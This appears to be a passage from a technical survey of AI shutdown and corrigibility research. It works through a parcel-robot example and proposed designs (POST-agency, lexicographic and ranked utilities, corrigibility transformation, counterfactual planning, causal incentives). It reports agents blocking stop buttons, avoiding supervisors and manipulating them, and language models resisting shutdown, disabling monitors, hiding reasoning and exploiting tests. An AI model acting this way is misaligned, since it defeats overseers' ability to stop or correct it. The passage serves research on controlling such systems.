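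1. The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It likes a higher chance of a better prospect at least as much as a lower chance.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind a lottery shifting probability from one to the other.
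5. It predicts what it will do at the next step and evaluates its present options accordingly.
6. It is indifferent to tampering as such, so two histories that differ only in what it tried to do to the button are equally good.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers the button pressed.

The proof reduces the three options to three lotteries over the same two prizes. Let U be what the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P what it expects if somebody does. Leaving the parcel robot's button alone gives U with probability 0.7 and P with probability 0.3, while preventing a press gives U for certain. Because the agent is indifferent to tampering as such, U is equally good whether or not the agent interfered to get it. The options then differ only in the chance of U, so an agent that prefers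 U to P takes the option with the highest chance of U. By the same argument, an agent that prefers P to U causes a press. The proof does not need a utility function, so the result is more general than the 2015 results of Soares and colleagues about expected-utility maximisers.

The first theorem does not establish whether an agent will have any preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem suggests that it often will, if it distinguishes outcomes finely enough to be useful. The parcel robot is indifferent when its payment is exactly 7. If the value of a delivery rises from 10 to 10.01 and the payment stays the same, the robot prefers an unpressed button. A robot that missed such differences would be indifferent more often, but it would choose worse routes.

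The third theorem concerns tampering that lowers utility now but raises it later. A more patient agent will give up more now to tamper. Suppose the robot multiplies later utility by a factor d. Blocking the button loses 1 unit now and saves an expected 2.1 later, so the robot blocks if 2.1d is more than 1, or d is above about 0.48. A robot with d = 0.4 leaves the button alone, but the same impatience makes it bad at planning, because it would also refuse to give up 1 unit today to gain 2 tomorrow.

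Thornley offers the theorems as a guide for designers, since an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one of the conditions. On a first look, he finds no condition for which it is clear both that designers could train a useful agent to break it and that breaking it would help.

### How much the theorems establish

Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he objects to its use in arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. His first objection is that the theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but prefers to drop it once told to. A request to shut down may similarly lead an agent to conclude that carrying on would go badly, as in the off-switch game. Or the agent may care about respecting requests, in which case it is not indifferent to tampering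 once it has received one.

Learning from the request gives less control over a planner with a fixed goal than this suggests. Suppose the robot is heading for the corridor because its model puts the probability of a wet floor at 0.05, and the supervisor, who has seen the water, asks it to stop. If the robot treats her request as evidence and raises the probability to 0.9, the corridor is worth −4.5, which is worse than stopping, worth 0. But the detour is still worth 7, so the robot takes the detour instead of stopping. It would stop only if it believed that every way of continuing was worth less than 0.

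It does help if the planner cares about shutdown requests, and the designer of a planner with an explicit goal function can add a term for them. A penalty of 5 for blocking the signal reduces the value of blocking from 6 to 1. But the penalty covers only the kinds of interference that the designer thought of. If the signal does not reach the basement, a route through the basement that takes one extra leg is worth 6 and incurs no penalty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty with a small grid world, in which an agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. If the designer penalises refusing the request, the agent first makes a detour to a button that disables requests. If she rewards accepting it, the agent keeps going back over the tile until it triggers a request.

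Thorstad next objects that the theorem does not concern catastrophes. An agent that sometimes fails to do what people want need not be so indifferent to them that it would ignore an emphatic warning of disaster, and he argues that nobody has yet supplied premises linking such failures to such indifference. This seems right. The parcel robot that blocks its button is a nuisance, and whether a more capable planner would be dangerous depends on what its goal function leaves out and what it can do. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), which predates Thorstad's paper, contains part of an answer. Thornley presents his design as a third line of defence, for use if developers fail both to align an agent fully and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. A designer can want such a fallback without first showing that disaster is likely.

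Experiments on language models are weak evidence about these planners, because language models have no written goal function. Thorstad reviews one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared, so unclear instructions explain at least some of it.

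Thorstad's last objection is that the proposed remedies make agents less useful. The size of the loss depends on the remedy, and each of the following designs loses something different.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

The theorem about discriminating agents assumes that preferences are *complete*, which here means that when an agent prefers neither of two options, slightly improving one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley proposes building agents without this property. His example is a person who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. No single utility scale can represent these choices.

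The proposed agent has preferences only between histories in which it runs for the same length of time before shutting down. It chooses at random between histories of different lengths, however much better one of them may be. Thornley proves that this, together with other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+, which means roughly that the agent maximises expected utility as if it were certain that nothing it does affects when it will shut down.

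For the parcel robot, this means keeping the probability of a stop at 0.3 in every plan. Leaving the button alone is worth 4.9, as before. Blocking is now worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.9, because the calculation subtracts 1 for blocking but doesn't count the reduced chance of a stop. The robot therefore leaves the button alone, and it would do so whatever value its goal function assigned to parcels, which is the main attraction of the design. Its explanation has to state that it computed 3.9 using a probability of being stopped that is wrong for that plan according to its own world model.

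One worry is that people could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. It might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint, ending up with a flavor it likes less than the one it started with. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

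The drawback appears when a longer run would be better for everyone. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, the robot has no reason to give anything up to recharge, even if a charge would let it deliver a hundred more parcels. Thorstad makes this point about an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in grid worlds where pressing a button lengthens the game. They reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, so that the agents learned to vary it. The agents spread their choices almost as evenly as possible over the available lengths and collected nearly as many coins as they could *for the length they had chosen*.

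The second measure does not reflect the loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the long game and gets two, while a neutral agent averages 1.5 and still gets a perfect score. If the long game offered a hundred coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, still with a perfect score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

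Hudson raises a different problem. After a shutdown command, the agent may still have a tiny chance of continuing to run, and because it ignores how likely it is to run for different lengths of time, it plans as if that chance were a certainty. So it may keep preparing for a future in which it is still running, despite the supervisor's command.

### An instruction that outranks the task

Benavoli and colleagues start from a goal function that adds a value for shutting down to the value of the task. If shutting down is worth less than 7 to the parcel robot, it ignores the supervisor's order to stop, and if it is worth more than 7, the robot stops without being told. They show that no such sum can make a planner both obedient and useful if the value of shutting down is independent of the supervisor's instruction. That value has to be high when she says stop and low otherwise.

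It also has to be high enough. If obeying a stop order is worth 100, the robot obeys while carrying one parcel but not when carrying a load worth 150. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a *lexicographic* utility, with which the planner compares two plans first on whether they respect the instruction, and considers the task only if they tie. This gives up the Archimedean property, the assumption that enough of a lesser good can always outweigh a greater one.

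For the parcel robot, the top level must also cover the period before she gives any instruction. If it only prohibits disobeying, the robot can block the signal without disobeying, and the task level favours doing so, at 6 against 4.9. Putting the task second also makes the robot less useful, because the task never outweighs even a tiny difference at the top level. If one route has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the signal and another has none, the robot takes the second, however long it is. The explanation is simple, though: "You told me to stop, and that comes before the parcel."

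Benavoli and colleagues warn that this dependence on the instruction would be hard for a planner to learn from examples of people's preferences. They also report Schlatter and colleagues' finding that most language models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence.

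### Five utilities in order of rank

Nayebi argues that the problem comes from giving a planner a single stream of reward. He considers environments where a shutdown action gives 0 reward forever, a "rewire" action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward, and some catastrophic states that people dread have positive reward. He proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 conditions in every such environment.

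The proof has a part for each feature. The planner avoids the shutdown action whenever continuing is worth more than 0. It rewires itself whenever it can. If the largest genuine reward is 1, the rewired reward is 2.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, then rewiring is worth 21, while earning genuine rewards is worth at most 10. If a valuable resource lies beyond a catastrophe, the best plan passes through the catastrophe.

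The step about rewiring applies to a planner that values whatever number its reward channel will show in future, but not to one that scores future outcomes with its current goal function, such as the parcel robot. The robot gains nothing from rewiring, because rewiring delivers no parcels. The argument about the shutdown action does apply to the robot, but it only repeats the result of the parcel calculation.

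Nayebi's alternative has five separate utilities, which reward, in order of rank, waiting for the supervisor's approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He multiplies each by a weight and adds them up, with gaps between the weights large enough that the task can never outweigh the rest. If the parcel robot's payoffs lie between −21 and 21 and the task has a weight of 1, weights of 87, 45, 44 and 43 for the other four satisfy his inequalities in the simplest case. The robot then gets 87 for waiting and −87 for acting without approval, a difference of 174, while its task payoffs can differ by at most 42.

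Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, the best policy for this planner always waits for approval, never lies and never makes an avoidable irreversible change. Unlike the results about planners that defer out of uncertainty, this one holds whatever the supervisor knows and however often she errs. But the utilities still add up to a single number, and the planner waits because the top-ranked utility rewards waiting. Nayebi's game has no action that overwrites the rewards, so the result does not answer the part of the impossibility proof that concerns rewiring.

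The planner asks before every action, so it needs its supervisor's constant attention. Its obedience also doesn't guarantee a good result. In Nayebi's example, acting is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. A careless supervisor approves everything, so the result is −2 even though the planner is perfectly corrigible. If the supervisor instead stops every action she expects to be worse than shutdown, and shutdown is not harmful on average, the expected result is at least 0.

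Nayebi extends the guarantee to planners that act over many steps, build other agents, and have learned their utilities imperfectly. The probability of a violation then has an upper bound that grows with the errors in the learned utilities and in the planning. This version is seriously restricted, because later rewards could outweigh a present violation, and raising the weight on waiting rules this out only if the discount factor is below one half. At one half, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value. For more patient planners, he suggests capping the rewards. As in Thornley's third theorem, more patient planners are harder to control.

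If an attacker can rewrite the planner, no general method can determine whether the rewritten planner will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this by constructing an agent that misbehaves if and only if a given computer program halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts. Checking the planner's behavior over a limited number of steps remains feasible.

### Scoring plans as if the planner could refuse

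Hudson's method turns almost any goal into one that accepts correction. The designer first lets the planner refuse a stop without penalty. Blocking the button then becomes pointless, because refusing achieves the same thing with less effort. The designer then replaces the goal function with one that rewards the planner when it chooses an action. The reward is the action's expected value under the original goal *if the planner refused all stops*. The planner receives this reward whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts.

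| Plan | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Take the detour, refuse any stop | 7 | 7 |
| Take the detour, accept a stop | 4.9 | 7 + δ |
| Block the signal, refuse any stop | 6 | 6 |
| Block the signal, accept a stop | 6 | 6 + δ |

The planner takes the detour and accepts a stop. It has no reason to provoke one, because it gets the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not she presses the button. It also has no reason to protect its future rewards, because it considers only its current reward, although that reward reflects a long-term prediction.

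Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that it performs as well as the original until the first request for a change. No other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard if the comparison leaves out the effects of updates. The proofs assume that the original goal places no value on its own preservation, and that the planner's goal affects the world only through its actions. Refusing must also reduce utility only slightly. If each refusal reduced it by 4, taking the detour and refusing would be worth 7 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8, less than the 6 for blocking, so the planner would choose blocking under the new goal as well. The new goal also doesn't rule out interference that loses no utility, because this ties with leaving the button alone.

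So the loss in usefulness is close to zero, but the planner gives no weight to the supervisor's ability to stop it. It would not replace the flat battery in her button, and if its best route ran through the basement, it would lose her signal by accident. A planner with an explicit model could calculate the value of refusing without actually being able to refuse, which comes close to leaving the button out of its planning model.

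Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds. In the first, agents had to cross tiles that sent shutdown signals through either an authorised or an unauthorised channel, and they could disable each channel with a separate button. The right behaviour was to disable only the unauthorised channel. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this. Agents with ordinary training, with small or large rewards for accepting, or with acceptance hard-coded almost never did. In the second, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. Large rewards for accepting the change worked almost as well as the transformation, except that those agents often passed up ripe fruit next to them to seek correction, because the reward was too large, as it was for the parcel robot with a reward of 9.

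In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an exploit. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time and tried to disguise their reasoning 17.3% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, these figures fell to 1.0% and 0.1%. The models still exploited the tests 92.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% under the first prompt. This fits the theory, because the transformation makes a planner accept correction but leaves its original goal unchanged. However, the experiment changed only the prompt, so it is evidence about how models follow a described goal, not about how agents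 trained to have that goal would behave.

### Shutdown as the goal

A planner that gets more utility from being shut down than from continuing will try to get itself shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers using this deliberately, an idea that Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, had discussed earlier. The planner's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is the useful task. The designer makes shutdown hard to reach, so a planner of ordinary ability does best by working on the task. A dangerously capable one would reach the button and switch itself off, without the supervisor having to recognise the danger or act on it.

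Conitzer imagines two enclosures, one inside the other, with the button between them. The outer enclosure is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that a planner with any worrying ability can use it to escape. If the worry is unrestricted internet access, for example, the designer sets up a public web page that triggers shutdown when the planner visits it. The planner must also want to shut down quickly and without side effects, since it could otherwise pursue shutdown by blowing up the world or by first building other systems to make sure it stays off.

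Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this scheme would never create a dangerous system. He assumes that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level sufficient to escape the inner enclosure. He also assumes that developers will test a system between the two levels before building anything stronger, that this system will escape and press the button at once, and that the developers will then stop. The conclusion follows immediately from these assumptions, which Conitzer presents as strong and useful mainly for showing what could go wrong.

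The planner may waste effort looking for ways out instead of working on its task. Conitzer expects that designers can set things up so that the planner soon does better by giving up the search. It would be worse if a planner worked well for years, until people depended on it, and then found a way out. The assumption about developers is also doubtful, because each time a planner shuts itself down, its owners have a commercial reason to strengthen the inner enclosure and switch it back on.

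## The counterfactual planner: leaving the stop button out of the model

The designs above change a planner's goal function or the kind of preferences it has. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) keeps the goal function and changes the causal model instead. His planner finds the best action in a model that differs from the real world in a way the designer chose, then performs that action in the real world. If pressing the stop button has no effect in the model, blocking the button has no benefit there. Holtman writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem-solving. But the construction works for any planner whose model a designer can alter, including the parcel robot.

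### One world to learn in, another to plan in

Holtman draws two diagrams for each planner. The *learning world* shows the planner as it actually runs. At each step the environment is in some state, the planner acts, and the environment moves to a new state according to a rule S, which the designer need not know. The planner adds the old state, the action and the new state to a growing record. A learning procedure turns this record into a prediction rule L. Holtman calls the procedure reasonable if L eventually comes close enough to S for the purpose at hand. (A designer can also supply L in advance, as with the parcel robot.)

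The *planning world* is a second diagram, which the planner builds inside its own computer. It starts from the present state, uses L in place of S, and includes rewards. The planner finds the policy with the highest expected reward in this diagram. It then performs that policy's action for the present state in the real world, records the result and builds a new planning world for the next step.

If the planning world predicts the future of the learning world as well as L allows, the planner is an ordinary one, which Holtman calls *factual*. In a *counterfactual* planner, the designer makes the planning world inaccurate on purpose. In Holtman's simplest example, the designer cuts the diagram off after N steps. The planner runs indefinitely but always plans as if nothing more than N steps ahead mattered. It therefore never starts a project whose benefits would come later than that, and the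 people who check its plans have less to foresee.

### Three interlocks

An interlock is a mechanism that stops a machine under set conditions. Holtman's planner has three: a stop button, a time limit, and a ceiling on the expected utility that the planner computes for its best plan. The planner's mode *m* starts at "go" and switches permanently to "stop" when any of the three triggers. Its policy is

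$$\pi(o,s,m)=\begin{cases}\pi^*_p(s) & \text{if } m=\text{go}\\ \text{do nothing} & \text{if } m=\text{stop}\end{cases}$$

where *o* is the record, *s* the present state and π*ₚ the best policy in the planning world. The planning world has no mode. The supervisor can press the button there too, but the planner carries on acting regardless.

For the parcel robot, leaving the button alone is therefore worth 7 in the model and blocking the signal is worth 6, so the robot leaves the button alone. In the real world the supervisor still presses it 30% of the time and the robot still stops, so the true value of the plan is 4.9. The designer doesn't have to calculate compensation or update it during the run. On the last leg, the model gives 9 for carrying on and 8 for blocking the signal.

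The ceiling on expected utility guards against a planner that becomes powerful faster than people can react. Holtman measures power by the ability to achieve goals, whether that ability comes from intelligence or from resources. An honest delivery never gives the parcel robot a utility above 9, so the designer might set the ceiling at 10. If the robot found a way to take control of fifty other robots and computed an expected utility of 350, the interlock would stop it before it took the first step. Because the model also leaves out the ceiling, the robot has no reason to look for plans that score just below it.

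Holtman argues that expecting a sufficiently intelligent planner to remove interlocks that reduce its reward confuses the machine with the planner in its model. Only the planning world has the reward function. The real machine performs whatever action the planning calculation returns, so more intelligence only produces a better solution to the same altered problem. This seems right for a machine that really is built like this. An engineer can check whether a program with a separate planning step works this way, but cannot assume it of a system that developers have only trained to imitate such a program.

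### The input terminal

A stop button can only end a run, so Holtman adds a terminal through which people can correct the planner's goal by sending it a new reward function while it runs. In his example, the owners want to make people happy and begin by rewarding the planner for the number of smiling people. When the owners find it using drugs to make people smile, they send a reward function that doesn't count drug-induced smiles.

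The terminal is dangerous if the planning world is factual. Suppose that the current function counts new paperclips and that the planner has two actions. Making paperclips yields 10 now and doesn't affect the terminal, so the next step brings at most 10 more. Typing in a function that gives 10^10000 whatever happens yields nothing now but 10^10000 on the next step, so the planner prefers it. Even if the planner had only a 1% chance of getting past the people who guard the terminal, trying would be worth 10^9998 in expectation.

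The problem in the diagram is the arrow from the terminal's signal at each step to the reward at that step. Holtman re-routes these arrows so they all start from the signal at the *present* step. The planner then scores every future step in the plan with the function that is on the terminal now. Typing in the huge function no longer changes the second reward, so it is the same for both actions. Making paperclips brings 10 on the first step and typing brings 0, so the planner makes paperclips.

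People can still change the goal, because at every step the planner builds a new planning world from whatever function is on the terminal at that time. If the parcel robot's supervisor raises the penalty for breakage before the robot sets off, it uses the new penalty to choose its route, and it has no reason to block her message or to get her to send it.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

Holtman defines indifference with a substitution. Take a planning diagram *p* and a variable X in it, and make a copy *q* in which an arbitrary rule D determines X. The planner is indifferent to X if the two diagrams have the same expected utility for every possible D:

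$$\forall D:\quad \mathcal{U}_p=\mathcal{U}_q$$

The arrows in a causal diagram are often enough to show that a planner is indifferent to a variable X. The planner is indifferent if X lies downstream of a decision and no directed path runs from a decision through X to a utility node. In the factual parcel diagram, such a path runs from the decision about blocking, through the signal and whether the robot stops, to the payoff. Holtman's planning world breaks this path. In the terminal example, he also has to delete the arrows from future signals to future actions, because a signal that affected a later action could affect the reward through that action.

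A missing path guarantees indifference whatever the numbers are, but a planner can also be indifferent when the path exists, as the robot that received a payment of exactly 7 when stopped was, because two effects along the path cancelled. Holtman had earlier built an input-terminal planner with balancing terms of this sort, and he reports that it behaves exactly like the planner with re-routed arrows. The safety property can be seen in the new planner's diagram, whereas dense proofs were needed to establish it for the earlier one.

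The test comes from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* gave the first graphical criterion for *intervention incentives*. These turned out to cover too much, because they include events that the agent can't bring about, as *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out. For example, a robot without a mop would benefit from a dry floor, but that benefit can't affect which actions it chooses.

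*Agent Incentives* therefore defines an *instrumental control incentive*, which requires that the planner can influence the variable and gain by it. Let the planner take its best action, but let X take the value it would have had under some other action *a*. There is an incentive if the expected utility changes:

$$EU(b, X_a) \neq EU(b, X_b)$$

Here *b* is the planner's best action given what it has observed, and the second entry shows which action sets the value of X. The factual parcel robot's best action is to block the signal, which is worth 6. If it blocked the signal but the signal still got through as often as it does without blocking, the robot would receive 3.9, the value that Thornley's agent computes for blocking. The difference of 2.1 is the part of the robot's utility that comes from controlling the signal. For problems with a single decision, a diagram allows such an incentive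 exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility.

*Agent Incentives* also defines a *response incentive*, which exists when every optimal policy reacts to changes in a variable. A supervisor would like her planner to have a response incentive for her stop request but no control incentive. Holtman's altered model removes the control incentive but provides no response incentive, so the rule that switches the mode to "stop" must be outside the planning calculation.

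### Letting a variable take its natural course

Another way to cut the path is to keep the stop button in the model but ignore the planner's influence on it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* develops this approach for *delicate* variables, such as people's political beliefs, where a reward is hard to write and deliberate influence can easily do harm. When the planner scores an action, it gives these variables the values they would have had under some default action, so it counts only the effects that reach its reward along other paths.

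In the paper's illustration, an agent's goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent that plans with the person's position fixed at "on the path" calculates no benefit from pushing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent uses the person's new position in its next plan and takes the short way.

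The choice of default can matter a lot. Suppose the parcel robot can also use a goods lift. This saves a leg and makes the run worth 8, but if someone stops the robot in the lift's doorway, the doors crush the parcel and the run is worth −20. The table shows each plan's true value and the value it gets in two kinds of altered model. In the right-hand column, the default is to leave the button alone, so the chance of a stop stays at 0.3 in every plan.

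| Plan | True value | Button has no effect | Chance of a stop fixed at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 4.9 | 7 | 4.9 |
| Detour, block the signal | 6 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Lift | −0.4 | 8 | −0.4 |
| Lift, block the signal | 7 | 7 | −1.4 |

A factual planner blocks the signal and takes the lift. Holtman's planner leaves the signal alone and takes the lift because its model has no stops to prepare for. In reality, this is the worst of the four plans. The path-specific planner leaves the signal alone and sensibly takes the detour, because its model predicts stops as often as they really occur.

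This requires an estimate of what would have happened under the default action. *Path-Specific Objectives* notes that experiments can't supply such estimates without further assumptions, except for effects within one step. A simulation can supply them, and a planner with an explicit causal model already has one.

Removing the incentive to influence a variable also doesn't protect it from side effects. The paper calls a variable *stable* if such side effects are unlikely to do harm. In its simulation of a content recommender, users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in their preferences without much loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, so the users' preferences weren't stable.

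### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Whether a planner lacks an incentive depends on how it computes. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) instead defines control by how the planner and the person interact. In the paper's model, the planner acts, the person may request shutdown, the planner decides how to respond, and it then shuts down or continues. The model separates shutdown from the decision to obey because a planner that has built helpers may be unable to shut them all down.

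They call a planner *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. It is *obedient* if it would certainly shut down whenever the person asked, even in situations where she wouldn't ask. It *ensures vigilance* if she always requests shutdown when continuing is worth less to her than shutdown, given the information she has. It is *cautious* if shutting it down has an expected utility of at least 0 for her. Such a planner can't do harm on average. It stops whenever her information makes continuing worse than shutdown, so her expected utility is at least as high as if it always shut down, which is at least 0 because the planner is cautious.

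The parcel robot with no effective button in its model can fail every condition. It is disobedient if the battery in the supervisor's button is flat or if its best route runs through the basement, where her signal doesn't reach. Carey and Everitt credit Jessica Taylor with a method that deals with this, called *causal indifference*. The planner adds its scores in two worlds, one where nobody requests shutdown and one where somebody does, and ignores its own influence on which one occurs. Suppose that failing to stop on request scores −10. With a flat battery, the robot gets 7 − 10 = −3. Replacing the battery lowers its score without a request by 0.1, but lets it stop when asked, so it gets 6.9 + 0 = 6.9 and replaces the battery. With a working button, leaving the signal alone scores 7 and blocking it scores 6 − 10 = −4.

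Vigilance is harder to ensure. Suppose people in a hallway step aside when the robot announces that it has completed its safety check, which saves it a leg of its trip. The robot then makes the announcement whether or not it has done the check. It does this to save the leg, not to protect itself from the button, but the supervisor hears the announcement too and doesn't press the button when she should. In a small example of this kind by Carey and Everitt, manipulating the human earns the planner a little extra reward and sometimes keeps her from requesting a shutdown she would prefer. Planners built with utility indifference and planners built with causal indifference both manipulate her, which leaves her with an expected utility of −1/4 instead of the 0 she would get from a shutdown.

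The goods lift case shows a failure of caution. Once the robot is in the doors, stopping it is worth −20, so a vigilant supervisor lets it continue even if she would rather it had never gone there. Holtman suggests that a more advanced planner could follow a prepared shutdown routine instead of doing nothing. Here, the robot would clear the doors before shutting down.

Carey and Everitt also consider planners that work out for themselves when to shut down, which they call *shutdown aligned*. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. If it knows how the manipulation distorts her request, it can shut down in exactly the right cases. But if her wishes change so that she only wants the chatbot to obey, this policy gives her a utility of −1, while shutdown gives 0. They prove that a planner does at least as well as shutdown under every change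 in the user's wishes that leaves her vigilance intact if and only if the planner is obedient and ensures vigilance. This is a good reason to prefer a planner that follows shutdown requests to one that decides for itself when to shut down.

They propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three conditions. They acknowledge that checking vigilance and caution exactly requires the human's true utility function, and that a designer who had this function could simply tell the planner to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having other AI systems debate a plan's merits in front of the human.

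### How the incentive comes back

Holtman acknowledges that removing the button's effect from the model removes only the *direct* incentive to block it. Coercion is his example of an indirect incentive. A paperclip planner might consider threatening people to make them help it. The people in its model still believe that the button works, so threats are more effective if the planner blocks access to the button first. The parcel robot could have a milder incentive of the same kind. Suppose people clear a one-leg path through the meeting room only for a robot they know they can't stop. Blocking the signal and taking that path is worth 9 − 1 = 8 in the model, more than the 7 for leaving the button alone. The incentive disappears if the planner expects people to always reach the button first. The ceiling on expected utility may also catch such a plan, but it wouldn't catch this one, because 8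 is below the ceiling of 10.

Although the planner is indifferent to the terminal's signal, it may still interfere with the terminal because the metal and electronics in it could become paperclips or spare parts. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of scrap and parts closer by, so that taking the terminal apart is never the easiest way to get materials.

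A stranger difficulty is that the button or terminal does nothing in the planner's model, so an accurate model of people will predict that they try something else after using it. Holtman reports that in simulations from his earlier work, the modelled people attacked the agent because they had no working terminal. Suppose the parcel robot's model predicts that when the supervisor presses the button and nothing happens, she always grabs the robot and ends the run. Staying within her reach is then worth 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, while a route that is one leg longer and avoids her is worth 6, so the robot avoids her. The same two values led the factual robot to block the signal, and if the button has a short range, avoiding her has the same result as blocking it.

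When a planner has symbolic states, the designer can edit more of its model than the stop button. Holtman discusses adding an imaginary barrier around the planner's computer, or giving the people in the model weapons they don't really have, so that the planner won't expect to win a fight. He warns that making the modelled people stronger could make a planner with an input terminal more dangerous, because of the conflict just described. Removing some of people's real weapons from the model works better with the terminal. The stop button, which the model leaves out, is one such weapon.

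If the reward depends on a sensor, a planner can gain by feeding the sensor false readings. Holtman proposes capping the reward, so that tampering can bring at most some total B, and surrounding the equipment with alarms. If setting off an alarm carries a penalty of 200B, a plan with a 1% chance of being detected has an expected penalty of 2B, which is more than tampering can bring. He also describes a *honeypot*, a button that brings a reward greater than B and is protected by weaker penalties than the rest of the equipment. A planner that learns to fool the alarms goes to the honeypot first, and pressing the button triggers an interlock. In Conitzer's similar scheme, the planner presses the button because its goal is to be switched off, whereas Holtman's planner presses it because its model doesn't include the interlock.

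Some risks come from learning. An error in L can make an action look best in the planning world even though it damages an interlock in the real one, and a planner that tries random actions to learn may damage an interlock by chance. Holtman thinks no technique can eliminate these risks in an environment that contains people, so he recommends several redundant safeguards. He also leaves open how to stop a second planner built by the first. The first planner has no reason to give the second one interlocks, because they would bring no reward in the planning world.

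### Explanations from a false model

If the supervisor asks the parcel robot why it left the button alone, the robot can answer that it computed 7 for leaving the signal alone and 6 for blocking it. The robot did choose by comparing those numbers, but the 7 is a false forecast. A colleague who relies on it to promise a customer that the parcel will arrive will be wrong three times in ten.

The table with the goods lift shows where each altered model goes wrong. The model in which the button has no effect gives the true value of every plan that includes blocking the signal, because blocking makes its assumption true, but it overrates plans that leave the signal alone. The path-specific model gives the true value of plans that leave the signal alone but underrates plans that block it. Both planners leave the signal alone, so the path-specific planner's explanation contains a correct forecast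 for the plan it carries out, which is usually the one people ask about.

With Holtman's interlocks, the planner uses the same prediction rule as a factual planner, and its only false assumption is that it will keep acting after a press. An explanation can state this in one sentence: "I chose as if your button did nothing." That is enough when the assumption affects only the robot's own progress, but it is less helpful when the assumption changes the predictions about people. The robot that avoids the supervisor would explain that she might grab it, which would baffle her, because she has a working button and no reason to grab the robot. To understand this, she has to imagine how she would behave if her button didn't work.

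A designer could also give the planner a factual model to use only for reports. The robot could then report that blocking the signal would really have been worth 6 and leaving it alone 4.9, but that it chose using a different model in which the button had no effect. This account is true and complete, and it doesn't restore the incentive to block the signal as long as no choice depends on the factual numbers.

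But if a planner chooses the wording of its forecasts and scores them by whether they come true, it gains by wording them so that people make them come true. Holtman's *counterfactual oracle*, a system that only answers questions, avoids this by planning in a world where people see a blank screen whatever it answers. Its answers then predict what would happen if nobody read them, which is useful for warnings about events that people want to prevent. The answers are harder to interpret if the people in the model react to the blank screen by consulting a second oracle.

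## Explaining a choice by the parts of its expected utility

"The detour scores 7 and the corridor 6" is a true account of why the parcel robot takes the detour at p = 0.2. But the supervisor can do little with it, because she doesn't think in units of utility. She cares about whether parcels arrive, whether they break and how long they take. The goal function has a separate part for each of these, so a robot that keeps the parts separate until the end of its calculation can report them:

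| Part of the goal function | Corridor | Detour | Detour minus corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact delivery (+10) | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| Breakage (−20) | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Time (−1 per leg) | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | +1 |

The detour gains 1 in expected delivery value and 2 in avoided breakage, and loses 2 in time, for a net gain of 1. A supervisor who thinks the robot is dawdling can see from this breakdown what it gains by travelling the two extra legs.

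Having symbolic states is not enough for a planner to produce such an account. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about reasoning systems in general. Early expert systems explained a decision by listing the rules that led to it, but the lists left out the system's goals and its strategy for reaching them. An explanation that splits the expected utility into terms includes the goals, but a large planner still needs a way to decide which terms to show.

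### The fewest terms that justify an action

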